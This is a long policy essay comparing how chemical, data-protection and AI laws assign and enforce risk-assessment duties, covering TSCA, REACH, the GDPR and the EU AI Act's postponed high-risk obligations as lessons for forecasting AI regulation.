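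The judges also objected to the cost. The EPA itself estimated that banning asbestos pipes, shingles and roof coatings would cost $200 million to $300 million and save about seven lives over 13 years, or about $30 million to $40 million per life. The court remarked that swallowed toothpicks would probably kill more people in that time. Nakayama (1992), in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, defended the decision as a case study in how judges can stop wasteful regulation. That defence is strong for those three products but weaker for brakes, which accounted for about 100 of the 148 lives the whole rule would save by the EPA's more cautious estimate. The judges praised the agency's work on brakes but rejected that ban as well, because the EPA had not properly examined whether cars with other brake linings would stop as safely.

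The EPA could have corrected its analysis and tried again, at least for brakes, but it never did. Rothschild (2024) writes in the Harvard Environmental Law Review that TSCA was long considered a "dead letter" after the ruling, and that the agency stopped trying to use it to prohibit chemicals.

### Five chemicals in forty years

GAO reported in 2009 that the EPA had controlled only five existing chemicals or chemical groups since 1976, and the number was still five when Congress rewrote the law in 2016. They were PCBs (a family of industrial coolants), the CFC gases used in spray cans, dioxin, asbestos, and a chromium compound used in cooling towers. That count overstates the EPA's record, because Congress had ordered the PCB ban in the Act itself and the court had struck down most of the asbestos rule.

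All five rules date from before the 1991 decision. The EPA issued about one every three years in TSCA's first fifteen years and none in the next twenty-five. The ruling mattered, but the earlier pace was already very slow, with 62,000 chemicals to consider. A law that makes the regulator prove its case chemical by chemical can be weak even without an adverse court ruling.

TSCA was hollowed out, in the sense used for assessment duties. Congress had not repealed any of it, so a survey that counted only repeals would have recorded the law as surviving.

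### The revival of 2016

In 2016 Congress amended TSCA by passing the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act, which the House approved by 403 votes to 12. By then the chemical industry wanted a new law too, because states had begun to restrict chemicals on their own and the bill limited their power to do so. Large manufacturers already had to produce safety data for Europe, which probably made an American programme look less threatening.

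| | 1976 Act | After 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing existing chemicals | The EPA may | The EPA must, with at least 20 reviews under way from the end of 2019 |
| Judging whether a risk is unreasonable | Costs count | Only health and the environment count |
| Choosing a control | The least burdensome adequate one | Whatever removes the unreasonable risk, after considering costs |
| Ordering tests | A full rulemaking, usually after evidence of danger | An administrative order is enough |
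| Time allowed | No deadline | Three years for an evaluation and two for a rule, with limited extensions |

A badly weakened law can evidently be restored, but the date was hard to foresee. If a forecaster had asked every January from 1992 whether Congress would repair TSCA within ten years, the correct answer would have been no through 2006 and yes from 2007. The statute's text and the court's reading of it were the same in both periods. The changes happened in the states and in Europe, so someone studying TSCA alone would have had little warning.

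The EPA soon fell behind schedule on the revived duty, as often happens with legal deadlines. It picked ten chemicals for its first evaluations in December 2016 and had until June 2020 to finish them, counting the longest extension. It finished only the one on the solvent methylene chloride in time, and the other nine over the next seven months. In December 2019 it started on twenty more, due by mid-2023 at the latest, and finished none of those on time. Bergeson (2026), in *EPA Releases Draft Risk Evaluations*, reports that the agency put out drafts for two of the twenty in October 2026, more than three years after the final versions were due.

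The new law did produce restrictions, though. In March 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies still imported, and gave some chlorine plants up to twelve years to stop using it. By the end of that year it had also issued rules restricting methylene chloride, trichloroethylene, perchloroethylene and carbon tetrachloride. The EPA thus restricted five chemicals in one year, as many as in TSCA's first forty years, before the reform. A forecast that used the earlier rate as a base rate would have been far too low.

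The asbestos ban then went to the same court as the earlier ban. Chemical industry groups sued, and so did supporters of a stronger rule, including the United Steelworkers union and the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization. The supporters' side filed its reply brief in September 2025 (Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization, 2025).

### The programme in 2025 and 2026

The first rule made under the 2016 mandate to be tested in court covered methylene chloride, a chemical used in paint strippers whose fumes have killed dozens of workers. The EPA's 2024 rule banned 40 of the chemical's 53 uses and allowed the other 13 under strict conditions. It limited the chemical in the air of those workplaces to an average of 2 parts per million over eight hours, down from 25 under older workplace safety rules.

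The Trump administration inherited the case. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025) reports that the EPA told the Fifth Circuit in May 2025 it would no longer defend two of the positions behind the rule: its practice of judging a chemical as a whole instead of use by use, and its assumption that workers wear no protective equipment. Bloomberg Government's *Judges Mull Impact of EPA’s Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (2025) reports that judges asked about these abandoned policies at the June hearing.

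On 15 September 2026 the court cancelled the rule. *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026) reports that the court required the EPA to find an unreasonable risk separately for each use, and found that the agency had no good evidence that workers go unprotected. The amended Act also lets the EPA regulate only "to the extent necessary" to remove the unreasonable risk, which the judges read as a limit on blanket bans. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) predicts far-reaching effects on the whole programme, because the court held the EPA to "substantial evidence", a tougher standard than most agencies face.

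The same court relied on those words when it overturned the asbestos rule in 1991. When Congress rewrote the Act, it deleted "least burdensome" but kept the standard of evidence, which the court applied again here. The agency now has less to prove, since it no longer has to cost every milder option before it bans anything, and it may be able to meet the standard that remains. Bergeson (2026), in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*, recounts that in June 2020, during Trump's first term, the EPA assessed 53 uses of methylene chloride individually and found an unreasonable risk to health in 47. The agency could start from those findings if it wanted a new rule, but whether it wants one is less clear, after it gave up part of its own defence.

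Other parts of the programme have slowed too. The EPA has repeatedly delayed a rule requiring manufacturers to report on PFAS, the long-lasting "forever chemicals". In August 2026 the Senate rejected a Democratic attempt to bring the reporting date forward, which Susan Collins of Maine was the only Republican to support (Borst, 2026, *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline*). Citizens can petition the EPA to act on a chemical and sue if it refuses. One such suit led a court to order the EPA to regulate fluoride in drinking water, but an appeals court cancelled the order in May without deciding whether fluoride is harmful (Beveridge & Diamond, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water*).

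Congress has not cut the statute itself. Senators worked on an overhaul in 2026, and SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026) notes that more than 30 scientists, health professionals and campaigners urged them not to weaken the law. The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. Aidala (2026), in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thinks the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees companies pay towards the programme but will probably leave the rest of TSCA alone. A second long dormancy is possible, since the court is hostile, the agency is unenthusiastic and Congress is unlikely to amend the law in either direction. But the EPA is still producing evaluations, which it was not required to do in the 1990s.

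### Europe puts the duty on companies

European law once had the same gap. It exempted about 100,000 substances on the market by 1981 from the tests it required for newer ones. From 1993, public authorities had to assess the older substances themselves. They chose 141 as priorities and assessed them slowly.

The EU's REACH regulation (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), adopted in December 2006, reversed the arrangement. Any company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance in a year must send the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) a dossier on its hazards, volumes and uses, with more data required at higher tonnages. A company that does not register a substance may not sell it. The regulation phased in existing substances, with registration due in 2010 for the largest volumes and in 2018 for the smallest.

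By the end of 2018, companies had submitted 66,000 registration dossiers covering 16,500 substances, according to the *REACH Evaluation Joint Action Plan*, which ECHA and the European Commission drew up in 2019.

The same plan cites work by two German federal institutes on the quality of 3,800 dossiers for substances registered at more than 1,000 tonnes a year. A third met the information requirements, a third probably did not, and the institutes could not tell about the rest. The share of adequate dossiers therefore lies between one third and two thirds. These were the chemicals that Europe uses in the largest amounts, made by the companies that could best afford the tests.

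The European Environmental Bureau (EEB), a federation of environmental groups, gives a worse figure. Its *Chemical Evaluation report* says that 70% of more than 2,000 dossiers that ECHA evaluated failed the legal requirements. But ECHA did not choose the dossiers at random. CHEManager's *ECHA Publishes Progress Report 2017* explains that most of the 1,952 registrations checked since 2008 already had suspected gaps. The 70% is therefore a poor estimate of the failure rate among ordinary dossiers. The German figures are a better guide, although they cover only the highest-volume chemicals.

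ECHA's plan gives several reasons for the gaps. REACH lets companies avoid new animal tests by arguing from existing data or from similar substances, and far more companies did so than lawmakers had expected, often with weak scientific justification. Companies also had little incentive to update a dossier after filing it. A company that filed a thin dossier could start selling at once, and because ECHA had to check only 5% of dossiers in each tonnage band, it would probably never contact the company about the problem.

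The EU responded in 2020 by raising the minimum share of dossiers to be checked from 5% to 20%, to be reached by 2027 at the latest, though ECHA expected no extra staff for the work. Product Safety Letter's *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025* (2026) gives the latest annual results, in which 214 checks led to 208 requests for more data and ECHA judged 70% of the replies it received that year sufficient. The number of requests is high, but here too the agency tends to pick dossiers where it expects problems. The 70% figure is more encouraging, since it suggests that most companies supply missing data when asked.

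ECHA's five-yearly report on REACH, published in June 2026, describes both progress and shortcomings. The EU Transition Pathways' *Sectorial reports* page highlights better dossiers and a long backlog of substances awaiting full evaluation, while SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026) notes poor data and late updates. Imports are the weakest area. Inspectors in 29 countries carried out 2,603 checks, and the Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026) reports that one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration.

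### A revision promised and dropped

In October 2020 the Commission announced that it would revise REACH to improve the dossiers, identify the most dangerous substances more reliably, simplify the procedures for restricting them and close the gap on imports. It then postponed the proposal several times. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports that a draft reached the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal panel for checking impact assessments. The Board rejected it on 26 September 2025, so the requirement to assess new laws helped to block stricter rules on assessing chemicals.

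On 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told the European Parliament that the revision would not go ahead. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026) reports that chemical industry groups welcomed the decision and civil society groups opposed it. It also cites Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying and counted 93 meetings between members of the Commission and industry, compared with 14 with civil society. The Commission still plans smaller changes through comitology, a procedure in which committees of national officials approve technical amendments without a new law.

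The chemical industry fought REACH hard before 2006. SCI's *EU REACH regulation* reports that twenty years later the German chemical association VCI called the regulation a "world-class benchmark" and was glad it was left unchanged. VCI's position is partly tactical, since the revision might have added duties. But companies that have paid for their dossiers also have a reason to want stable rules, and the Council's paper reports that firms repeatedly asked for stability. Their interest in stability makes an established duty harder to repeal, but also harder to strengthen.

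The EU has mostly simplified rules related to REACH rather than REACH itself. In July 2025, as part of a wider programme to cut the burden of EU rules, the Commission proposed a chemicals package that would relax requirements on labels, cosmetics and fertilisers. Later that year the EU postponed new labelling rules to January 2028. A separate proposal on how ECHA is run was still before the Council in 2026 (Council of the European Union, 2026). None of these measures removes the duty to register. In terms of the five outcomes, the registration duty has held for two decades, with tighter checks since 2020, while the promised stronger version stalled.

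### The burden of proof as a design choice

The two laws had similar aims and for years covered many of the same chemicals, sold by the same companies, but they differed in who had to act first.

| | TSCA, 1976 to 2016 | REACH |
|---|---|---|
| Who must produce the data | The EPA, or a company if the EPA can justify an order | The company |
| If nobody does anything | The chemical stays on sale | The company may not sell it |
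| Typical failure | The regulator never acts | The company files a poor dossier |

Moving the burden from regulators to companies produced much more information. Even if only a third of the dossiers on high-volume chemicals were adequate, the share that clearly passed in the German sample, REACH yielded about 1,270 adequate ones in roughly its first decade. The EPA required tests on fewer than 200 chemicals in nearly thirty years. Europe and the United States also differ in other ways, including how readily companies sue their regulators, so Europe's own history is better evidence. Authorities there had also made little progress while the burden was on them.

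More information about a chemical does not automatically lead to more protection. In Europe, officials must make a further case before they limit a substance, even when its dossier is good. The 2016 reform in the United States left most of the burden with the EPA but set deadlines and made it easier to order tests. Those changes were enough for the EPA to issue the five rules of 2024 once an administration wanted them.

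A forecaster should therefore first find out what happens under an AI law if no one acts. If a regulator must show that a system is dangerous before it can demand an assessment, the early years of TSCA suggest that it will rarely demand one, and the forecaster should give real weight to the possibility that the duty will be weakened until it has little effect. If developers may not release a system without an assessment, most will probably produce one, as chemical companies did. The forecast then depends on how many of those assessments anyone checks, and whether a developer can lose access to the market for a bad one.

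## Europe's data protection law, the GDPR

Like the EU's chemicals regulation, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes the organisation that creates a risk responsible for assessing it. But a chemical company must register before going ahead, whereas an organisation that assesses its use of personal data normally keeps the result on file and goes ahead. Forecasts that Europe's AI rules will spread as the GDPR did are about the legal text, so they don't imply that strong enforcement will come with it.

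### From the 1995 directive to 2018

The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 required each member state to pass its own law on personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Organisations generally had to notify a national authority before they processed such data by computer, and the authority was supposed to examine the riskier cases in advance. Lawmakers later concluded, in the GDPR's preamble, that these notifications took time and money but did not always protect people better. Partly to cut paperwork, they replaced the notifications with a duty on organisations to assess their own high-risk uses of personal data.

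The European Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012 as a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state. Companies lobbied hard against it, and members of the European Parliament tabled almost 4,000 amendments. Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013 helped the supporters, and in March 2014 Parliament backed the text by 621 votes to 10. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and gave organisations two years to prepare. It began to apply on 25 May 2018, as planned.

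### The data protection impact assessment

An organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment when its use of personal data is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. The GDPR names three cases that always qualify: automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with serious effects on them, large-scale use of sensitive data such as health records, and large-scale monitoring of public places. The first case would include software that automatically rejects job applicants.

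For everything else, organisations rely on lists. The Council of the EU's *Comments from MS on Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a working paper that reproduces a Commission proposal with German suggestions beside it, explains that each national regulator must currently publish a list of activities that need an assessment, and may publish another of those that don't. In 2017 the regulators also agreed on nine warning signs, including vulnerable people and new technology, and advised that an activity with two of them usually needs an assessment.

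The assessment has to be finished before the processing starts, and it has four required parts:

1. a description of the processing and its purposes;
2. a judgement of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes;
3. an assessment of the risks to the people concerned;
4. the measures that will reduce those risks.

The organisation must take advice from its data protection officer, if it has one, and ask the people affected for their views "where appropriate". It must consult the regulator only if the risk would still be high after the planned measures. The regulator then has eight weeks, or fourteen in complex cases, to give written advice, and it can prohibit the processing.

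The organisation decides whether the remaining risk is high, and it has an obvious reason to conclude that it isn't. It also doesn't have to publish the assessment. Under NEPA, opponents of a railway could read the impact statement and sue over its gaps, whereas people whose data a company uses may never learn that an assessment exists. The maximum fine for breaking the rules on assessments is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is half the maximum for the most serious breaches of the GDPR.

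### How often and how well organisations assess

Nobody knows what share of the required assessments organisations carry out, because there is no public register of assessments and no count of the activities that require one. *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 45 studies of privacy assessments in Europe and elsewhere. It found a shortage of evidence on how widely organisations use them and whether they work, and some of the results contradicted each other.

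In 2019 Sweden's regulator fined the municipality of Skellefteå about €20,000 after a school tested facial recognition on 22 pupils to record attendance. The school had no valid legal ground for using the data, and its risk assessment was inadequate. The British government launched its Covid contact-tracing programme in May 2020 without the risk assessment required by the GDPR, and admitted this in July after the Open Rights Group, a campaign organisation, threatened to sue.

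In 2018, the Dutch justice ministry commissioned an assessment of Microsoft Office, which found that the software was sending Microsoft large amounts of data about how officials used it. After the ministry published the findings and negotiated with Microsoft, the company changed both the software and the contract. The Dutch state was buying for about 300,000 computers, which gave it leverage that most organisations lack when they assess a supplier's product.

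La villa numeris' *GDPR* (2026), a French position paper, says that organisations also tend to carry out assessments where the law doesn't require them, though it gives no count. Such excess is compatible with the failures above, since a cautious bank may assess everything while a hurried health department assesses nothing. All these cases became public because someone sued, investigated or chose to publish, so they can't be used to estimate a base rate.

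### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article and expanded on it in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). Bradford's argument is that the EU can set rules for the world without asking anyone, provided five conditions hold:

- its market is too large for companies to abandon;
- it has the expertise and powers to make and enforce rules;
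- it chooses stricter rules than other governments do;
- the rules cover something that can't easily move away, such as consumers, as opposed to capital;
- companies find it cheaper or easier to follow one standard everywhere than to run separate versions.

When all five conditions hold, companies adopt the European rule worldwide, which Bradford calls the de facto effect. Other governments may then pass similar laws, the de jure effect, often because companies that already comply want their domestic competitors to face the same costs. The GDPR gives governments another incentive to do so, because personal data flows more freely from the EU to countries whose protection the Commission judges adequate.

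In 2018 Microsoft extended the GDPR's main rights to its customers worldwide. Facebook offered similar privacy settings everywhere, but moved the contracts of more than 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish company to its American one, so that the GDPR no longer covered them. This let Facebook use one design worldwide without accepting the same legal liability everywhere.

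Counts of national data privacy laws don't show that the GDPR led governments to adopt them faster. Graham Greenleaf, an Australian legal scholar who has long tracked these laws, counted 89 countries with one in early 2012, 120 in January 2017 and 172 by early 2025. The total therefore grew by about 6.2 countries a year in the first five years and about 6.5 a year in the next eight. If the GDPR had caused the growth, the pace should have picked up by more than that. Many of the earlier laws followed the 1995 directive, so the growth before 2017 may also reflect European influence.

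The content of the newer laws is better evidence. Brazil's 2018 law, China's 2021 law and India's 2023 law all include some form of impact assessment, though India requires it only of organisations that the government designates as significant. China's law restricts companies far more than it does the state, and no independent regulator enforces it. Governments have copied the assessment duty into very different legal systems without copying the institutions that enforce it in Europe.

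### Nineteen states and no federal law

California passed the first comprehensive state privacy law in the United States in June 2018, a month after the GDPR began to apply. Another 18 states had passed one by the end of 2024: two in 2021, two in 2022, seven in 2023 and seven in 2024. This count leaves out Florida, whose law covers mainly very large companies. No state passed one in 2025, though someone extending the trend would have expected several more.

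California had its own reasons to act, although the timing suggests European influence. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had gathered enough signatures to put a privacy law to a public vote, and legislators rushed through a compromise to get the measure withdrawn. Chander, Kaminski and McGeveran argue in *Catalyzing Privacy Law* (2021) that California did more than the EU to set off the wave of American privacy legislation. Most of the later states chose a different model, drawn from a bill that failed in Washington State. That model borrowed European terms such as "controller", for the organisation that decides how to use the data, but left out much of the GDPR's substance. The GDPR requires a legal ground for every use of personal data, whereas these states mostly let companies use it until a customer objects.

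The duty to assess risk spread in some form to all the states except Utah and Iowa, though California added its version through regulations that took effect only in 2026. Under Virginia's law, which is typical of the rest, the company keeps the assessment confidential, the attorney general can ask to see it, and individuals can't sue over it.

Congress didn't pass a similar law. In July 2022 a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2, but the bill never reached a vote of the full House. Speaker Nancy Pelosi and other Californian politicians objected that it would override stronger protections in their state. A second bill failed in June 2024, when the same committee cancelled its session on it at the last minute. The spread of state laws had made a federal law more attractive to companies, which wanted one standard, but also harder to pass, because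 states now had protections to lose. The Brussels effect doesn't account for this kind of obstacle, and a forecast based on the number of countries copying the GDPR would have missed it.

### A slow start to enforcement

Under the GDPR, one national regulator leads each cross-border case, usually the one in the country where the company has its European headquarters. For Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Other regulators can object to the lead regulator's draft decisions, and the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, settles disputes.

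This arrangement produced little enforcement at first. In September 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a rights group, calculated that 98% of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland were unresolved. The Irish regulator disputed the figure. The privacy group noyb had filed complaints against Facebook and Instagram on the day the GDPR began to apply. The Irish regulator's draft decision accepted Meta's main legal argument, but the Board overruled it. The regulator then fined Meta €390 million in January 2023, more than four and a half years after the complaints.

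The sums then grew quickly. The law firm DLA Piper, in its annual survey of January 2026, put total fines since 2018 at €7.1 billion, of which Ireland had imposed just over €4 billion. Five decisions account for about 46% of the total:

| Company | Regulator | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (data transfers to the US) | Ireland | 2023 | €1.2 billion |
| Amazon | Luxembourg | 2021 | €746 million |
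| TikTok | Ireland | 2025 | €530 million |
| Meta (children's data on Instagram) | Ireland | 2022 | €405 million |
| Meta (advertising on Facebook and Instagram) | Ireland | 2023 | €390 million |

An ordinary company faces less enforcement than the total suggests. Using the Board's own statistics for 2018 to 2023, noyb calculated that only 1.3% of cases before the regulators ended in a fine. Many complaints are minor or mistaken, so not every case should end in a fine, but most organisations can expect never to pay one. Companies have also appealed most of the largest fines. Regulators rarely punish a company only for a missing assessment. In the Instagram case, the missing assessment was one of several breaches, and the main offence was exposing children's contact details.

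In November 2025 the EU adopted a regulation to speed up cross-border cases. It gives the lead regulator 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more for complex cases, and sets a shorter procedure for simple ones. It applies from April 2027, almost nine years after the GDPR did.

### The proposal to amend the GDPR

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU laws on data, privacy and cybersecurity. Turki (2026), on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page, notes that the Commission proposed it without a comprehensive impact assessment of its own. She also reports that the European Trade Union Institute concluded in a study that the package would weaken workers' data rights.

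The part of the Commission's proposal on AI training concerns the legal grounds for using personal data. These grounds include consent and "legitimate interests", which lets an organisation use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the interests of the people concerned. A new Article 88c would confirm that AI developers may rely on legitimate interests, while giving people an unconditional right to object. The proposal would also add an exception for sensitive data that remains in a training set despite the developer's efforts to keep it out.

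Developers were already relying on legitimate interests as a legal basis. Meta, for example, began training on Europeans' public posts on that basis in May 2025, after pausing for almost a year at the Irish regulator's request. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April note explaining the presidency's compromise text to the member states, said that regulators had already explicitly accepted this basis and that the article added no legal certainty. Several governments also disliked singling out one technology in a law meant to cover all technologies. The presidency proposed deleting the article.

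In June, Denmark complained in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) that so many changes left "not much simplification". By October the AI article was back in the text. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that the member states' version keeps the balancing test and applies the right to object to all AI processing, whatever its legal ground. Developers would have to delete any sensitive data they find or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the system's outputs.

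The member states rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. But part of that change survives in a new article on pseudonymised data, which is data whose names and other direct identifiers have been replaced. According to Cornelißen, such data would not count as personal for a recipient who can't identify the people behind it. Campaigners at noyb call the result "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). That description is hard to reconcile with companies' existing use of a legal ground for this practice, but the new article would make the practice much harder to challenge in court.

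The assessment duty would change less. The Commission's text keeps the high-risk test but replaces the national lists with two EU-wide lists, one of activities that need an assessment and one of activities that don't. It also adds a common template and method, with reviews at least every three years. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the EU's data protection authorities supported this but worried about the Commission's power to modify the documents. Germany wanted the Board to decide instead. The Council of the EU's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), gave the Board control of the lists.

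Control of the lists matters because broad exemptions could remove most of the duty's effect without any change to the clause that creates it. The proposal would also make more depend on the term "high risk". Organisations must now report a data breach to the regulator unless it is unlikely to pose any risk. Under the proposal, they would have to report it only when the risk is high.

The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. Parliament has many amendments to settle, and noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analyses more than 1,000 on privacy alone. EU leaders had asked in March for agreement on every such package by the end of 2026. The separate changes to the AI Act met that deadline and took effect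 in July, but the GDPR changes will miss it.

As of December 2026, the GDPR's requirement to carry out data protection impact assessments has been in force for eight and a half years. It will very probably survive the negotiations, since neither the Commission nor the member states have proposed removing it. The contents of the list of exemptions are much less certain.

### From data protection to AI

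Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung tested the analogy in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), while the EU's AI Act was still a draft. They applied Bradford's conditions and judged that parts of the Act would probably influence both companies and governments abroad. The GDPR's record supported the forecast about governments. Legislatures had copied its vocabulary and its requirement for assessments for years, including in American states that rejected most of the rest. Some of those states later considered AI bills modeled on Europe's approach.

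The record gave no similar reason to expect strong enforcement. By 2021, a small Swedish municipality had paid a fine within 15 months, while the main complaints against Facebook remained open after three years. A forecaster could reasonably have expected AI law to bring a few early penalties against easy targets and a long wait for action against the large developers. Even that forecast would have assumed that the law started on time, as the GDPR did but the AI Act's main duties did not.

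Enforcement also depends on each country's own regulators, so a country that copies another's legal text doesn't copy its enforcement. Like the EU's AI Act, South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, places extra duties on "high-impact" systems, but the government announced that it would impose no fines for at least the first year.

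## The EU AI Act and its postponed duties

The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. Like the GDPR, the Act started on time, with bans on certain uses of AI in February 2025 and duties for developers of general-purpose models that August. Its largest set of duties, on "high-risk" systems, was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed it by up to 16 months.

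### What the Act requires

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk systems may go on sale if they meet a long list of requirements. Companies that offer chatbots and image generators mostly have to tell people they are dealing with AI. The Act adds almost no duties for other systems, such as spam filters.

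A system can be high-risk in two ways. Stand-alone systems qualify because of their use, for example sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. Built-in systems qualify because they are safety components of products that already need an outside safety check, such as surgical robots. The Act imposes three assessment duties on these systems:

- **Risk management.** The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, test the result, and repeat this throughout the system's life.
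- **Conformity assessment.** Before selling the system, the provider must check it against all the Act's requirements, which also cover data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Providers of most stand-alone systems do this check themselves. Some biometric systems and many products need an independent testing organisation, called a notified body.
- **Fundamental rights impact assessment.** Some of the organisations that use a high-risk system must study its likely effects on people before they first use it.

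As under REACH, a provider that does nothing may not sell its system. But the Act lets a provider decide that a system used in a sensitive field poses no significant risk and so isn't high-risk. The provider must document that decision and register the system in a public EU database.

### How the duties came to be postponed

The Act leaves the technical detail to European standards. A provider that follows them is presumed to comply, which is much easier than proving that it meets each requirement separately. The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline by a wide margin. Many member states were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the Act.

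Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act as an aide in the European Parliament, considers the second failure more serious. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, she points out that the standards are voluntary and companies can show compliance in other ways, but the law can't work without national enforcers. If Caroli is right, governments that had not met their own obligations later voted for a delay that their lateness helped to justify.

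The political climate had changed as well. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, argued in a report for the Commission that heavy regulation was partly to blame for Europe's economic weakness. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause and no grace period, but within five months the Commission proposed delaying some of the Act's duties.

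Under the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, proposed on 19 November 2025, the high-risk duties would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other tools were ready, and no later than December 2027. For AI built into products, the period was twelve months and the deadline was August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), an account by the law firm Cuatrecasas of where each change came from, explains that Parliament and the member states both rejected this mechanism and chose fixed dates. The final dates are the Commission's two deadlines, so the duties will no longer start sooner if the standards are ready early.

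Negotiators then disagreed over the list of product safety laws attached to the Act. Parliament wanted to move all of them into a section where product regulators, rather than the AI Act directly, set the rules for AI. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that this dispute delayed an agreement expected in late April 2026. In May the negotiators agreed to move only the law on machinery.

Without a deal, the high-risk duties would have started in August with no standards in place. Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) press release. The member states approved it on 29 June. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July.

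### Delayed, cut, kept and added

The law firm Cooley sets out the old and new dates:

| Duty | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties, stand-alone systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, AI built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content, for generators already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
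| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement against general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on "nudification" systems | None | 2 December 2026 |

The delay also has a lasting effect, because the Act mostly exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties start. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 need not comply until its design changes significantly. The final text of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extends this exemption to every later copy of the same type and model. The delay gives stand-alone systems 16 more months to qualify. Developers who keep redesigning their products will lose the exemption quickly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, a deadline already in the 2024 Act.

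The cuts are narrower. The high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) gives the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person. Ståhl and Romani, both officials of the European Trade Union Confederation, warn that workers depend on rules the Commission has yet to write. Under the new law, AI that only assists users or improves performance isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. That exception should keep the forklift's brakes in the high-risk group.

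Employers must now support their staff in learning about AI instead of making sure that they understand it, and staff don't have to reach any particular level. Providers that classify their own systems as low-risk must still register them, but can submit less information. The Commission had wanted to abolish both duties, but Parliament and the member states refused.

They also made the Act stricter by banning systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies to providers whose systems are meant to produce such material, or foreseeably do so because they lack reasonable safeguards. It was not in the Commission's proposal. Parliament and the member states each added a ban in March 2026, two months after a scandal over sexualised pictures of real people made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company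 xAI. Lawmakers used a bill meant to lighten the Act to extend it once the public was angry about a specific harm.

### Enforcement against model developers

The Commission's AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on schedule. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, explains that developers of these models had already been subject to the Act's duties for a year, but the Commission could investigate them, order corrections and impose fines only from 2 August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents. This too is an assessment duty, and it has stayed in force while the high-risk duties were postponed.

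The AI Office made its first formal requests for information on 24 August, just 22 days after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests came a few weeks after several laboratories disclosed security incidents. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Dozens of companies received them, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

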